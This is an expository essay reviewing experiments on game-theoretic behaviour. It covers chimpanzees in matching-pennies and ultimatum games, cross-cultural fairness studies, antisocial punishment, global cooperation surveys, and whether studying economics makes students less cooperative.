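Chimpanzees can provide indirect evidence about whether game-theoretic reasoning is innate or learned. In *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions* (Martin, Bhui and colleagues, 2014), six chimpanzees at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute played a version of matching pennies in three pairs, each a mother and her offspring. Each animal pressed the left or right square on a touch screen. One, the seeker, won pieces of apple if they chose the same side, and the other, the hider, won if they chose different sides. After each round, both saw what the other had pressed.

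The game had three versions. In the first, the seeker earned the same reward for a match on either side. In the other two, the seeker earned more for a match on the left, while the hider's rewards stayed the same.

When only the seeker's rewards change, equilibrium theory makes the odd prediction that the hider should change her behaviour and the seeker should not. Suppose a match earns the seeker four pieces of apple on the left and one on the right. The hider should then go right 80% of the time, because the seeker would earn the same on average by going left (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 pieces) as by going right (0.8 × 1 = 0.8). If the hider used any other mixture, the seeker could gain by favouring one side. The seeker should keep choosing each side half the time, because the hider could exploit any preference for the left.

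The chimpanzees did almost exactly this. The theory predicted that hiders would choose the right-hand option 50, 75 and 80% of the time in the three versions, and they chose it 50, 73 and 79% of the time. Seekers stayed close to 50%. Goeree and Holt's players usually went for a large prize if they had one, but those people played only once, while the chimpanzees had hundreds of rounds to learn that this didn't work.

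For a fairer comparison, Martin and colleagues had people play the third version repeatedly. Sixteen students in Japan played on the same kind of touch screen and won one-yen coins. In the village of Bossou in Guinea, twelve men played by placing bottle caps on a table, either way up. The winner received about a day's earnings, according to Caltech, where some of the researchers worked. On average, the people missed the equilibrium by 13.5 percentage points and the chimpanzees by 2. The gap remained when the researchers counted only the chimpanzees' first 400 rounds.

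Familiarity might explain part of the difference, because a mother and her offspring know each other's habits, and these chimpanzees had taken part in other touch-screen experiments. The researchers reply that the men in Bossou also knew one another well and sat face to face, yet did no better than the students. The much higher stakes did not help them either. Still, the comparison includes only six chimpanzees, all from one institute.

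If the difference is real, it may be because human brains lost some memory and pattern recognition as they specialised in language, as Tetsuro Matsuzawa hypothesises, or because chimpanzees live in more competitive groups. Martin and colleagues favour an evolutionary interpretation, but their account also includes practice, since young chimpanzees spend much of their time wrestling and chasing each other while human children turn to cooperative play. The experiment can't separate the effects of evolved capacity from those of practice.

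### Equilibrium without mind-reading

A hider could calculate that she should go right 80% of the time only if she knew what the seeker earns. The players did not know their opponents' rewards at the start of the experiment, so the chimpanzees must have reached the right proportions through experience, which doesn't require thinking about what the opponent believes or wants.

Suppose that the hider goes right only 60% of the time. In the example with four pieces of apple, the seeker then earns an average of 1.6 pieces by going left and 0.6 by going right. If she repeats whatever has earned her the most, she will drift to the left. The hider then wins more often on the right and drifts that way. Once the hider goes right more than 80% of the time, the right becomes the better side for the seeker too, and the seeker starts to drift back. The two may keep circling the equilibrium without settling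 on it, but over several hundred rounds their average choices can be close to what the theory predicts.

The mice in the matching-pennies experiment learned in roughly this way. *Prefrontal Contribution to Decision-Making under Free-Choice Conditions* (2017) describes a similar experiment in which two rhesus monkeys played against a computer by moving their eyes. It also treats an animal's past choices and rewards as a guide to its next choice.

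Martin and colleagues fitted a slightly more sophisticated rule to their data. A player keeps an estimate *p* of how likely the opponent is to go right. After each round the estimate becomes *p* + *η*(*P* − *p*), where *P* is 1 if the opponent went right and 0 if not, and *η* is the speed of learning. The player then tends to choose whichever side looks better. Unlike the mouse's rule, this one includes a prediction about the other player, but the prediction is only a running average, which could be used in the same way to forecast rain.

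Chimpanzees learned faster than people, but the evidence for this is modest and leaves out a quarter of the chimpanzees' sessions, in which an animal pressed one side nearly all the time. Those sessions are a reason for some caution about averages. A player who always goes left one day and always goes right the next has a perfect average of 50%, but any attentive opponent could beat her.

Chimpanzees may still be able to reason about others. Martin and colleagues cite evidence that the animals have many elements of theory of mind. To test whether chimpanzees use it in games, researchers would have to change the opponent's rewards in plain view and look at the chimpanzee's very next choice, before it could learn from new wins and losses.

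### Raisins and bananas

Ultimatum game experiments have led to a much more heated dispute about whether chimpanzees care about fairness. In *Chimpanzees Are Rational Maximizers in an Ultimatum Game*, Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007) tested eleven chimpanzees in Leipzig. Two sliding trays each held raisins in separate dishes for the two players. The proposer chose a tray and pulled it halfway. The responder could accept by pulling it the rest of the way, or refuse by leaving it alone for a minute, in which case neither got any raisins.

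One tray always held eight raisins for the proposer and two for the responder (8/2). The other tray varied:

| Raisins on the other tray | Proposers chose 8/2 | Responders refused 8/2 | Responders refused the other offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 75% | 5% | 0% |
| 2/8 | 87% | 7% | 0% |
| 8/2 | 100% | 11% | – |
| 10/0 | 54% | 14% | 44% |

People refuse an 8/2 split most often when the proposer could have offered 5/5, and least often when the only alternative was 10/0. The chimpanzees showed no such pattern and accepted nearly every offer except zero. Jensen and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees lack the human sensitivity to fairness.

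The responders' choices fit the standard prediction for selfish players reasonably well, but the proposers' don't. An offer of 10/0 succeeded 56% of the time and earned the proposer 5.6 raisins on average. An offer of 8/2 in the same game succeeded 86% of the time and earned 6.9, yet proposers still chose 10/0 in almost half of the trials. They don't seem to have considered how the responder would react to an offer of nothing, so the results are better evidence of selfishness than of strategic skill. Some proposers may not have noticed the difference between the two trays, since they failed to distinguish them in a separate check.

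Proctor, Williamson and colleagues (2013), in *Chimpanzees Play the Ultimatum Game*, thought that the trays were too complicated and the sight of food too tempting. They also pointed out that refusing meant sitting still. When other researchers made people wait a minute to refuse an offer, the people accepted most offers as well. In their own version, the proposer picked one of two tokens and passed it through a mesh to the responder, who could hand it to the experimenter in exchange for six slices of banana. One token split the slices 3/3 and the other 5/1. The researchers compared these choices with a test in which the partner had no part in the exchange:

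| Proposer and responder | Chose the equal token, passive partner | Chose the equal token, partner had to return it |
|---|---|---|
| KT and GA | 13% | 58% |
| LA and SH | 0% | 71% |
| MS and RT | 17% | 67% |
| SH and LA | 14% | 92% |

Preschool children playing for stickers also became less selfish when they needed their partner's cooperation. Proctor and colleagues inferred that the human sense of fairness has a long evolutionary history.

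No responder, ape or child, ever refused an offer. In *Do chimpanzees care about fairness?*, for which Yong (2013) interviewed both sides, Jensen called this "a fatal flaw" and saw no evidence that the proposers knew a refusal was possible. *Interpretative problems with chimpanzee ultimatum game*, a letter by Joseph Henrich and Joan Silk, makes a similar objection, that the researchers had never trained either species to refuse. Proctor answered that people also make fair offers without having experienced a refusal in the experiment. That is true, but those people have been told the rules of the game.

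The way the chimpanzees were selected also weakens the results. They could enter the experiment only if they had first chosen the selfish token at least 18 times out of 24. If the new procedure then confused a chimpanzee and it picked tokens at random, it would choose the equal token about half the time and seem to have become fairer. Only two of the four results, 71% and 92%, are reliably above half, and both come from the same two chimpanzees taking turns as proposer. In another pair, one responder spat water at the proposer and hit the mesh between them, so a proposer may also have been generous for reasons unrelated to refusals or fairness.

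More recent experiments mostly test whether apes respond to a partner's bargaining position. In Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano's *Chimpanzees and bonobos use social leverage in an ultimatum game* (2021), some responders had other food to fall back on if they refused an offer. Proposers made fairer offers to them, and these responders used their position to refuse unequal ones. This behaviour was missing from both earlier experiments, and it doesn't require a sense of fairness, because a responder with other food loses less by refusing. In *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game*, by Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and Haun (2024), two proposers competed for one responder, who could accept only one offer. The proposers raised their offers over successive trials. A proposer who had foreseen the responder's choice could have bid high from the start, so the gradual rise looks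 more like learning from losing food than like foresight.

Chimpanzees probably adjust to what their partners do, but these experiments don't establish how much they understand about why. If Jensen and colleagues are right about fairness, people acquired their concern for it after the human and chimpanzee lineages separated. That wouldn't mean it is innate in people, because they also bring up their young differently from chimpanzees. If upbringing is responsible, offers and refusals should vary between human societies that teach their children different rules about sharing.

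## Fifteen small-scale societies and comparisons between nations

Offers and refusals in the ultimatum game vary between societies, but experimenters were slow to discover this because they tested almost only university students. Students usually offer 40 to 45% of the money and refuse an offer of 20% about half the time. Early comparisons of students in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem and Tokyo showed only small differences. In 1996 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich ran the game among the Machiguenga, who plant small forest gardens in the Peruvian Amazon. They offered far less than students do, and almost nobody refused an offer.

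A dozen field researchers then took the game to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers, to find out whether the Machiguenga were an exception. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective*, report the results for 564 pairs of players. Each pair divided the equivalent of at least a day's local wages, played once and never learned who the other player was. These seven societies cover the whole range of average offers:

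| Society | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Lamalera (Indonesia) | 57% | 4 of 20 (invented offers) |
| Aché (Paraguay) | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Quichua (Ecuador) | 25% | 0 of 14 |

The Machiguenga most often offered 15%. Their families are almost economically independent of each other, and until recently they had no personal names, presumably because they seldom needed to refer to anyone outside their own kin. The people of Lamalera hunt whales in large crews. When a crew brings one in, a designated person cuts it into fixed shares for the harpooner, the crew, the sailmaker and others. In the game, 63% of Lamalera proposers offered exactly half, and most of the rest offered more. They divided packs of cigarettes because using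 money would have looked like gambling. The researcher replaced their offers with lower, invented ones to see whether anyone would refuse.

The Au refused offers above half about as often as offers below half. In their villages a gift creates a debt that the giver can call in at an awkward time, so people have good reason to turn down a large gift.

Proposers did not commonly make the smallest possible offer in any of the 15 societies, though selfish players should do so if they expect selfish responders. Responders came closer to the selfish prediction. They refused almost no offers in about half of the societies, although in some of these, such as the Aché, they received hardly any low offers.

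### Markets and cooperative work

Henrich and colleagues suspected that offers depend on how people make a living. They ranked the societies by how much economic life depends on working with people outside the close family, and by how often people buy and sell. To do this, the field researchers stood in a line, compared the society they had studied with the ones their neighbours in the line had studied, and changed places until nobody needed to move. They then averaged the market ranking with rankings of settlement size and political complexity, because the three were closely related.

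Average offers were higher in societies with more cooperative work and more involvement in markets. A society one standard deviation higher on either measure had average offers about half a standard deviation higher, and the two measures together accounted for 47% of the variation between societies. These correlations don't show whether trade makes people fairer or fair-minded people find it easier to trade.

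The pattern mostly disappeared among individuals. People who worked for wages, grew crops for sale or had more schooling did not consistently offer more than their neighbours. Among the Tsimane, a village's distance from the only market town made no difference either. If markets affect offers, they probably do so by changing what a whole community regards as normal, rather than by teaching each trader separately. Differences between the societies accounted for only about 12% of the variation in individual offers, so offers varied a good deal among people in the same society.

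A second project replaced the line-up with a better measure, the share of a household's calories that it buys instead of growing, hunting or fishing. In *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues (2010) tested 2,148 people in 15 populations, ten of them new. Every population played the dictator game, in which the first player divides the money and the second must accept the division. The first project had used this game in only three societies. The researchers added a game in which a third person could pay to punish the first player. When the share of calories a community bought was 20 percentage points higher, people offered 2 to 3.4 percentage points more of the money. Even with religion and personal circumstances included, the statistical models explained only 8 to 14% of the variation in individual offers.

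Christians and Muslims offered 6 to 10 percentage points more than followers of local religions in the dictator and ultimatum games. But few people in the sample followed a local religion, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for continent. They call any conclusion about religion tentative.

People in larger communities punished more. The researchers estimate that the most common response in a community of 50 people is to accept any offer, while in a community of 5,000 it is to refuse anything below half. They suggest that gossip and reputation enforce norms in a small group but work less well in a large one.

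These results count against the idea that generosity towards strangers comes directly from instincts that evolved in small bands. If it did, people who still live in small groups should be at least as generous as everyone else. Yet even the least generous population gave away an average of 26% in the dictator game, to people who could do nothing in return. Delton and colleagues' simulation could explain why some willingness to give exists everywhere, with local customs determining how much.

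### Offers and likely refusals

Two selfish people who reason equally well should make different offers if one lives among the Hadza and the other among the Machiguenga. Hadza responders refused 9 of 21 offers of 20% or less, but only 4 of 34 larger ones. At those rates, a proposer who offers 20% earns an average of 46% of the money, while one who offers 30% earns an average of 62%. Machiguenga responders refused only 1 of 10 offers of 20% or less. At that rate, a proposer who offers 20% earns an average of 72%, which is more than the 70% that an offer of 30% would earn if it were always accepted.

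Henrich and colleagues did a fuller version of this calculation wherever there were enough refusals. The Hadza and one group of Sangu farmers, also in Tanzania, offered roughly the amount that would have earned them the most, while proposers elsewhere generally offered more. Dislike of risk can't plausibly explain the higher offers. To account for those of the Shona in Zimbabwe, a person would have to value an even chance of winning $9 no more than four cents for certain.

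Caution about how other people would respond explains the offers better. In several societies, the average offer was just above any offer that people seemed at all likely to refuse, as if proposers had guessed that limit and stayed above it. This would be good strategic reasoning by people who didn't know the odds of refusal, but kind people would also offer more than they had to.

The Achuar and Quichua of Ecuador, who live side by side and often intermarry, provide an unusually clean comparison. The researcher paired them at random, so proposers from both groups faced the same mix of responders. The Achuar offered 43% on average and the Quichua 25%. The two groups must have expected different reactions or wanted different things, although chance may have exaggerated the gap because each group had about 15 proposers.

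The dictator game helps to separate kindness from anticipation of refusal, because the recipient cannot refuse. Among the Hadza, who often refused offers in the ultimatum game, average offers were 40% lower in the dictator game. They were 30% lower among the Orma, Kenyan herders who rarely refused, and 14% lower among the Tsimane, who never did. Three societies are too few to establish a pattern, but these differences are what we would expect if proposers anticipate refusals.

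How well people understood the game was only weakly related to what they offered. Among the Mapuche of Chile, researchers ranked players by how well they grasped its strategic nature, and the ranking did not predict offers, so a low offer is not evidence that a player understood the game better or worse than others.

### Do people in different places play the same game?

The Orma immediately recognised the public goods game. They called it "the harambee game", after the collections they hold to build a school or a road, and gave 58% of their money on average. In a real harambee, richer households are supposed to give more, and richer Orma gave more in the experiment too. Wealth made no difference to their offers in the ultimatum game, which didn't remind them of a harambee. They seem to have matched the public goods game to a familiar situation and then followed that situation's rules, much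 as Binmore would expect.

If players interpret the game differently, their choices don't measure a single trait called fairness. The researchers sometimes added to the problem. One explained the ultimatum game to the Aché by comparing it to how they share the fat of hunted animals, which may have encouraged generous offers. Henrich and colleagues reply that such variations in presentation have little effect on students, and that large differences between societies remained when the same person used the same procedure. Henrich himself got average offers of 26% from the Machiguenga, 34% from the Mapuche and 48% from students in Los Angeles who knew him personally.

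Another objection is that "society" may be the wrong unit of comparison. In 2011 Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace reported that 16 villages of one Indian people, the Pahari Korwa, differed in a public goods experiment about as much as whole societies had in earlier studies. The first project had also found differences within societies. For example, Hadza in the largest camp offered 40%, compared with 27% in the smaller camps, although people move between camps all the time.

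The difference between camps is a serious problem for attributing low offers to Hadza culture in general. But if anything, it strengthens the case that people learn how much to offer, because genetic differences are very unlikely to explain a gap between camps that constantly exchange members.

The samples were also small, with only ten pairs each among the Kazakhs and Torguuds of Mongolia. The average was 38 pairs, more than in the best-known comparison of students, but the evidence for a link between markets and offers still comes from only 15 societies, however many people play in each. The best answer to this objection is the 2010 project, which found the link again with mostly new populations and a more objective measure.

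### Punishing the generous

In the United States and Western Europe, groups in a public goods game had reliably contributed more when members could pay to punish each other. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) found in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* that punishment does not have this effect everywhere. They tested 1,120 students in 16 cities, who played in groups of four for ten rounds. Each student received 20 tokens a round, and every token put in the common pot returned 0.4 tokens to each member. In one version, students saw what the others had contributed and could then spend tokens on punishment. Each token spent took three away from the person punished.

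Each token given costs the giver a net 0.6 tokens. A player who gives five more tokens therefore loses 3, but recovers them if the others respond by spending one token less on punishing that player. A selfish player should give generously in a group that punishes only free riders, but keep the money in a group that punishes generous members just as harshly, because giving more there does not reduce the punishment.

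Both kinds of group turned out to exist. In Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham, students rarely punished anyone who had given at least as much as they had. In Muscat, Athens and Riyadh they did so often. The table gives the average number of tokens contributed, out of 20, in some of the cities:

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
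| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the cities and made no reliable difference in the other five. It raised free riders' contributions less in cities where students often punished generous members. This is consistent with free riders calculating their payoffs, although some may have felt less ashamed in those cities.

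Revenge probably explains some of the punishment of generous members. Students punished them more after being punished themselves, and although students didn't know who had punished them, they could reasonably guess that it was a generous member. Punishment of generous members was also more common in countries where people found tax evasion and fare dodging easier to excuse, and where the rule of law was weaker.

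In cities where students later punished generous group members heavily, students gave less even in the first round, before anyone had punished anybody. They seem to have arrived with a roughly accurate idea of how their fellow students would behave.

### Seventy societies and 125 countries

*Cross-Cultural Variation in Cooperation* (Spadaro, Graf and colleagues, 2022), the largest survey of the evidence, found very little variation in cooperation between societies after allowing for ten features of the experiments. It combined 1,506 studies of dilemmas between strangers in 70 societies. The researchers had registered 17 hypotheses in advance about influences such as the rule of law, religion, trust and collectivism, but none of these influences explained the remaining variation. A separate analysis of 41 American states gave the same result.

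Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2025), in *Global Evidence on Cooperation*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They point out that about 85% of the studies in the survey used unrepresentative student samples, 80% used Western samples, and the experiments differed in many ways that are hard to correct for. They instead gave the same choice to 50,339 people in 125 countries, as part of an international opinion poll. Each person could take $100 or $70 (or the local equivalent) and was matched with a stranger from the same country. If both took $70, the researchers would give $400 to a charity that fights global warming.

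Worldwide, 69% took the smaller amount. The share ranged from 28% in Egypt to more than 90% in Sweden, Iceland and Taiwan, far more variation than chance would produce. Cooperation was more common in richer countries and in those with stronger institutions.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because students in different countries have a lot in common, and experiments on them could easily miss differences between whole populations. But the 125-country experiment also has weaknesses. People may have differed in how much they cared about the climate or believed in the charity, rather than in their willingness to cooperate. They also knew that their choice would probably never count, because the researchers would draw one country and pay only a tenth of the participants there. The country figures correlate positively with those from a prisoner's dilemma experiment in 42 countries,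 but account for only about a tenth of the variation in them. We can be fairly confident that nations differ in cooperation, but much less confident about the size of the differences.

The climate game is nevertheless a better test of strategic thinking than an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, because cooperating alone helps nobody. Suppose the donation is worth *v* dollars to you and the other person cooperates with probability *p*. Cooperating costs you $30 and brings about the donation with probability *p*, so you should do it if *pv* is more than 30. *Most people cooperate* (University of Bonn, 2026), which describes further results from the same team, reports that people expected only 47% of others to cooperate. With that expectation, you should cooperate if the donation is worth more than about $64 to you, but the threshold would fall to about $43 if you knew the true figure, 69%.

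People who expected more cooperation were much more likely to cooperate. The effect was very large in Finland, where Amadae's students "just cooperate", and much smaller in Egypt. This difference could arise even if Egyptians are equally good strategists. Someone who values the donation at less than $30 should take the $100 whatever the other person does, and someone who values it at several hundred dollars should cooperate at almost any odds. Expectations matter only to people in between, and there may be more of them in Finland.

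In 124 of the 125 countries, people underestimated how many of their compatriots would cooperate. In Germany, people expected 48% to cooperate, but 86% did. When the researchers told some participants that most people in the world consider climate change a serious problem, expectations rose and so did cooperation, though only modestly according to SAFE (2026), a research institute in Frankfurt. The message may also have made the donation seem more worthwhile, so this isn't a pure test of whether people act on their expectations.

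### When children begin to differ

Studies of children can show when these differences appear. In 2013 Bailey House and colleagues reported on 326 children aged three to fourteen and 120 adults from six societies, including foragers, herders, gardeners and city dwellers. When sharing meant giving something up, young children in every society became less willing to share as they approached middle childhood. After that, the societies diverged as older children began to behave more like the adults around them. Children in all six societies shared more as they got older if they didn't have to give anything up, with little difference between societies.

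Adults in different societies more likely differ because children learn local rules about sacrifice than because of a fixed inborn trait. With an inborn trait, it would be odd for the differences to appear only at this age and only when sharing means giving something up. The older children weren't just getting better at predicting retaliation, because the recipients had no way to respond.

The divergence appears at roughly the ages when American children get better at Brocas and Carrillo's game with shapes, colours and letters. But learning how much your neighbours share, or what they will refuse, is different from learning to work out a best reply. The differences in offers and cooperation are good evidence that people learn norms and expectations, but they don't show whether people also have to learn to reason from them.

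None of these cross-cultural projects measured how many steps of reasoning people used, and the first usually excluded people who had trouble understanding the game. Researchers could give the shapes game to adults with little schooling in several small-scale societies, because its right answer doesn't depend on local ideas of fairness. They could also tell Machiguenga proposers that their next partners came from a place where people refuse nearly half of all low offers. Proposers who raised their offers at once would be responding to behaviour they expected but had never encountered at home.

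## Economics students: does studying the theory reduce cooperation?

Economics students offer the most direct test of Amadae's claim that game theory itself teaches people to see defection as the rational choice. They start studying the theory on a known date, and researchers can compare them with students who never study it. By contrast, it is hard to observe people learning local norms, because they absorb them over many years.

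### Graduate students and a common pot

*Economists free ride, does anyone else?* (Marwell and Ames, 1981) reported twelve public goods experiments, most of them with high school students in Wisconsin. In the basic version, each student had 225 tokens and supposedly belonged to a group of 80. A token earned one cent if the student kept it. If the student put it in the common pot, it earned about 2.2 cents for the whole group, so the student got back less than a thirtieth of a cent. The students still contributed 42% of their tokens on average, and most of the other versions gave similar results.

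In the last experiment, thirty-two graduate students in economics contributed only 20%. Marwell and Ames also asked participants what a fair contribution would be. About three-quarters of those in the other experiments said half or more, while over a third of the economics students refused to answer or gave answers too complicated to classify. Marwell and Ames then asked six prominent economists and a sociologist to predict how much people would contribute. One economist declined, and the others guessed about 20% on average, which matched what the economics students gave but was far less than high school students gave.

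This is weak evidence about the effect of teaching, though. The graduate students were in their first semester, and only two of them could name the theory behind the experiment. They were also older than the high school students and probably included more men, who tend to cooperate less in such experiments.

### Majors, promises and two teachers

Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, used a prisoner's dilemma. Students met in groups of three, talked for a while, and then went to separate rooms to choose whether to cooperate with each of the other two. Two cooperators got $2 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a lone defector got $3 while the cooperator got nothing. The researchers added a random amount to each payment so that nobody could work out what the others had done. These are the shares of choices that were defections:

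| | Economics majors | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| All games | 60.4% | 38.8% |
| Groups that could not make promises | 71.8% | 47.3% |
| Groups that could make promises | 28.6% | 25.9% |

Economics majors were more often men, but even after allowing for sex, year of study and the rules about talking, they were about 17 percentage points more likely to defect.

The difference nearly disappeared when students could make promises, although nobody could enforce a promise and the choices stayed secret. In the recorded conversations, everyone promised to cooperate, and most economics majors then did. Promises evidently still mattered to students who had taken economics courses, even though the standard lesson, as Amadae complains, leaves promises out. The students may have felt obliged to keep their word, or a partner's promise may have convinced them that the partner would cooperate.

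Frank and colleagues looked for an effect of training by comparing students in different years. In the groups without promises, first- and second-year students outside economics defected in 53.7% of their choices, compared with 40.2% for third- and fourth-year students. For economics majors the figures were 73.7% and 70.0%. The gap was thus 20 points in the early years and 30 points later. This is consistent with economics courses holding back a general trend towards cooperation, but the study did not follow the same students over time, and the gap would also grow if the more cooperative economics students switched to other subjects.

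The researchers then surveyed two introductory economics classes and an astronomy class at the start and end of a semester. One economics teacher was a game theorist who heavily emphasised the prisoner's dilemma, and the other specialised in the economic development of Maoist China. Students estimated how likely they were, and how likely other people were, to return a lost envelope containing $100 or to tell a supplier that it had forgotten to bill them for a computer. Students in the game theorist's class were the most likely to predict more dishonesty at the end of the semester than at the start, followed by those in the other economics class and then those in astronomy.

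There was only one teacher of each kind, and the two may have differed in many ways besides their interest in game theory. The students also had nothing to lose by their answers. Conversable Economist's *Maybe Studying Economics Does Not Make You Selfish* (2024) points out that a course might make students readier to admit selfish motives without changing what they do. Yezer et al. (1996), in *Does Studying Economics Discourage cooperation*, wanted researchers to compare such answers with real behaviour, and left envelopes of money in classrooms. Ifcher and Zarghamee, in *The rapid evolution of homo economicus*, report that the envelopes left in economics classes were more likely to reach the people they were addressed to.

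### Separating selection from training

Economics students may behave differently because of what they learn (training), or because people who were already different choose economics (selection). A comparison of economics students with others at a single point in time can't distinguish the two.

Measuring both groups before and after a course helps separate the course's effect from differences that already existed. Suppose that economics students give away $4.00 of $10 at the start of a semester and $3.50 at the end, while nutrition students give away $5.00 and then $4.60. The economics students give $1.10 less at the end, but they already gave $1.00 less at the start, so the estimated effect of the economics course is a 10-cent reduction. This method assumes that without the course both groups' giving would have changed by the same amount. It also can't show how the course would affect students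 in general, because those who choose economics may be unusually easy for it to influence.

Differences between economics students and others before any teaching are well documented. Frey and Meier (2003) studied donations to a fund for Swiss students in need. Quartz's *Economics is making us greedier* reports that, among more than 28,000 students, 62% of economics students gave at least once, compared with 69% of others. Before their first lecture, 71% of the students who had chosen economics gave, compared with 75% of the rest. The overall gap is larger, but it mixes students at different stages, and according to Ifcher and Zarghamee, Frey and Meier found no sign that studying economics reduced giving. Bauman and Rose (2011), who also studied donations, found that students who chose to major in economics were already less likely to give. They found that studying economics reduced giving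 only among students who took some economics courses while majoring in something else.

*Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?* (Girardi 2024) describes a before-and-after study that Daniele Girardi, Sai Madhurika Mamunuru, Simon Halliday and Samuel Bowles ran at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The 207 students came from one nutrition class and four classes in intermediate microeconomics, the course that exposes undergraduates most intensively to models of selfish people. At the start and end of the semester, the students played games that measured generosity and reciprocity, with money at stake, and they also earned money for correctly guessing what others would do.

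The economics students began the semester slightly less generous, but the course had no discernible effect on their behaviour or on what they expected of others. An early version of the paper, *Does Economics Make you Selfish?* (Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues, 2019), also compared conventional classes with classes that used a different curriculum, and reported little or no effect on generosity or expectations. The only notable change was that economics students became less opposed to a very restrictive statement about immigration.

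This is good evidence against a large effect of one semester, but it doesn't rule out a small one. In the early version, 156 of the 202 students took economics, so the comparison group was small. On the immigration question, the margin of error was about a quarter of a standard deviation either way. Students also usually take an introductory course before an intermediate one. If their first encounter with the theory changes them, that change would have happened before the intermediate course and would appear in the results as selection.

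By contrast, Sundemo and Löfgren (2025) found in *Do business and economics studies erode prosocial values?* that business and economics students became less prosocial over time than a comparable control group. They followed more than 900 students from three successive intakes of a bachelor's programme, and younger students changed more. The longer period and the greater effect on younger students could both explain why a single intermediate course seemed to have no effect.

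Petersen, Sonnabend and Weibler (2025), in *Do Fields of Study Shape Social Preferences?*, also found an effect, using data collected in Berlin in 2010. They compared 218 business and social work students in their first and final terms, using six games where participants only decided how much to leave for someone else. First-term business students left an average of 39% for the other person, and first-term social work students left 46%. Final-term business students left the least. Selection and training accounted for roughly equal parts of the difference between final-term business students and first-term social work students in the probability of taking everything. Final-term social work students behaved much like first-term ones.

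The students were again different people in each year, so selfish students may have been more likely to finish the business degree. Petersen and colleagues reply that if one type of student had dropped out, first- and final-term students in the same field might have differed in their broader values, but their questionnaire answers showed no reliable difference. This supports their case somewhat. It also suggests that any effect of training was on how students behave in this kind of game rather than on their values in general.

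The closest evidence to a random assignment of whole degrees comes from China, where universities admit students to popular subjects by exam score. Students just above the cutoff for economics are much like those just below it, who have to study something else. Petersen and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues (2021) used these cutoffs and found no difference between the two groups in the trust, dictator and ultimatum games. This design deals with selection better than any comparison of volunteers, but the result may not apply to students elsewhere, who may be taught different material or start with different expectations.

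### Changing behaviour in an hour

Researchers can randomly assign a short lesson much more easily than a degree. Ifcher and Zarghamee did this in 2016 with 276 first- and second-year students at Santa Clara University in California. The students played four games, read a lesson on a computer screen and played the games again, all without learning any results in between. One lesson explained that economists assume people are self-interested and maximise their own payments, and then worked out the best choices in the prisoner's dilemma and the ultimatum game. A control lesson explained how economists design and draw games. In the money rows of the table, amounts are averages out of $20:

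| | Self-interest lesson, before and after | Control lesson, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Offer in the ultimatum game | $8.76, then $4.70 | $8.37, then $7.76 |
| Lowest offer accepted | $4.37, then $2.65 | $4.69, then $4.01 |
| Amount given in the dictator game | $4.89, then $3.10 | $5.07, then $4.72 |
| Contribution to a common pot | $6.99, then $5.99 | $6.83, then $6.45 |
| Defection in the prisoner's dilemma | 59%, then 82% | 63%, then 74% |

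Defection rose by 12 percentage points more after the self-interest lesson than after the control lesson, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among students who had correctly answered questions about the game, the difference was 16 points and statistically significant. The changes in the ultimatum and dictator games were clearer, but the change in contributions to the common pot was too small to distinguish from chance. A third lesson, about how people actually play, made almost no difference.

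The computer assigned the lessons at random, so selection can't explain these results, but obedience might. The self-interest lesson was headed "How to play games such as those you just played", and the students played them again minutes later. Many may have taken it as advice on how to do the task properly. Ifcher and Zarghamee answer that students feel similar pressure from a teacher in an ordinary classroom. That is fair, but ordinary students then leave the classroom and deal with people who haven't just read the lesson.

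Before the lesson, the 72 students who had already studied game theory defected more than the rest (71% against 56%) and offered less in the ultimatum game. Yet the lesson affected students with earlier training in game theory or economics at least as much as it affected the others. If their courses had permanently taught them to play selfishly, the lesson should have changed their play less. Girardi and colleagues suggest that the effects of such brief exposure may be temporary, but nobody in this experiment played again a week later to test that.

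The lesson also didn't make the students better strategists. In the ultimatum game, proposers who had read it moved towards the equilibrium for selfish players by making lower offers. The share of their offers that responders accepted dropped by 16 percentage points, from 82%, and they earned no more on average than proposers who had read the control lesson. About two-thirds of the students had read one of the other two lessons and had little reason to start accepting low offers. A proposer who anticipated this would have kept offering a reasonable amount.

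### Skill, expectations or concern for others

A course could make students better at analysing games, change what they expect of other people, or make them care less about others. Any of these changes could lower cooperation, but only the first would be evidence that students learn game-theoretic reasoning.

None of these experiments measured that skill well, but the public goods result is suggestive. The lesson didn't cover the public goods game, and the students didn't reliably contribute less in it, even though contributing nothing is a dominant strategy for the same reason that defecting is in the prisoner's dilemma. They may have had trouble applying an argument to a new game, as the chess masters did. They did give less in the dictator game, which the lesson also left out, but they could see without any argument that giving money away would leave them with less.

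There is better evidence that economics students expect less from other people. Gerlach (2017), in *The games economists play*, had 165 students at a British university divide £12 with another person, while a third person could pay £2 to change the division. Economics students offered £2.83 on average and other students about £4.77. Both groups thought a fair amount was a little over £5, and economics students were not reliably less likely to mention fairness when explaining their offers. But economics students expected to receive only £2.88, while students of arts and sciences expected about £4.10. Gerlach estimated that these lower expectations accounted for 53% of the difference in offers.

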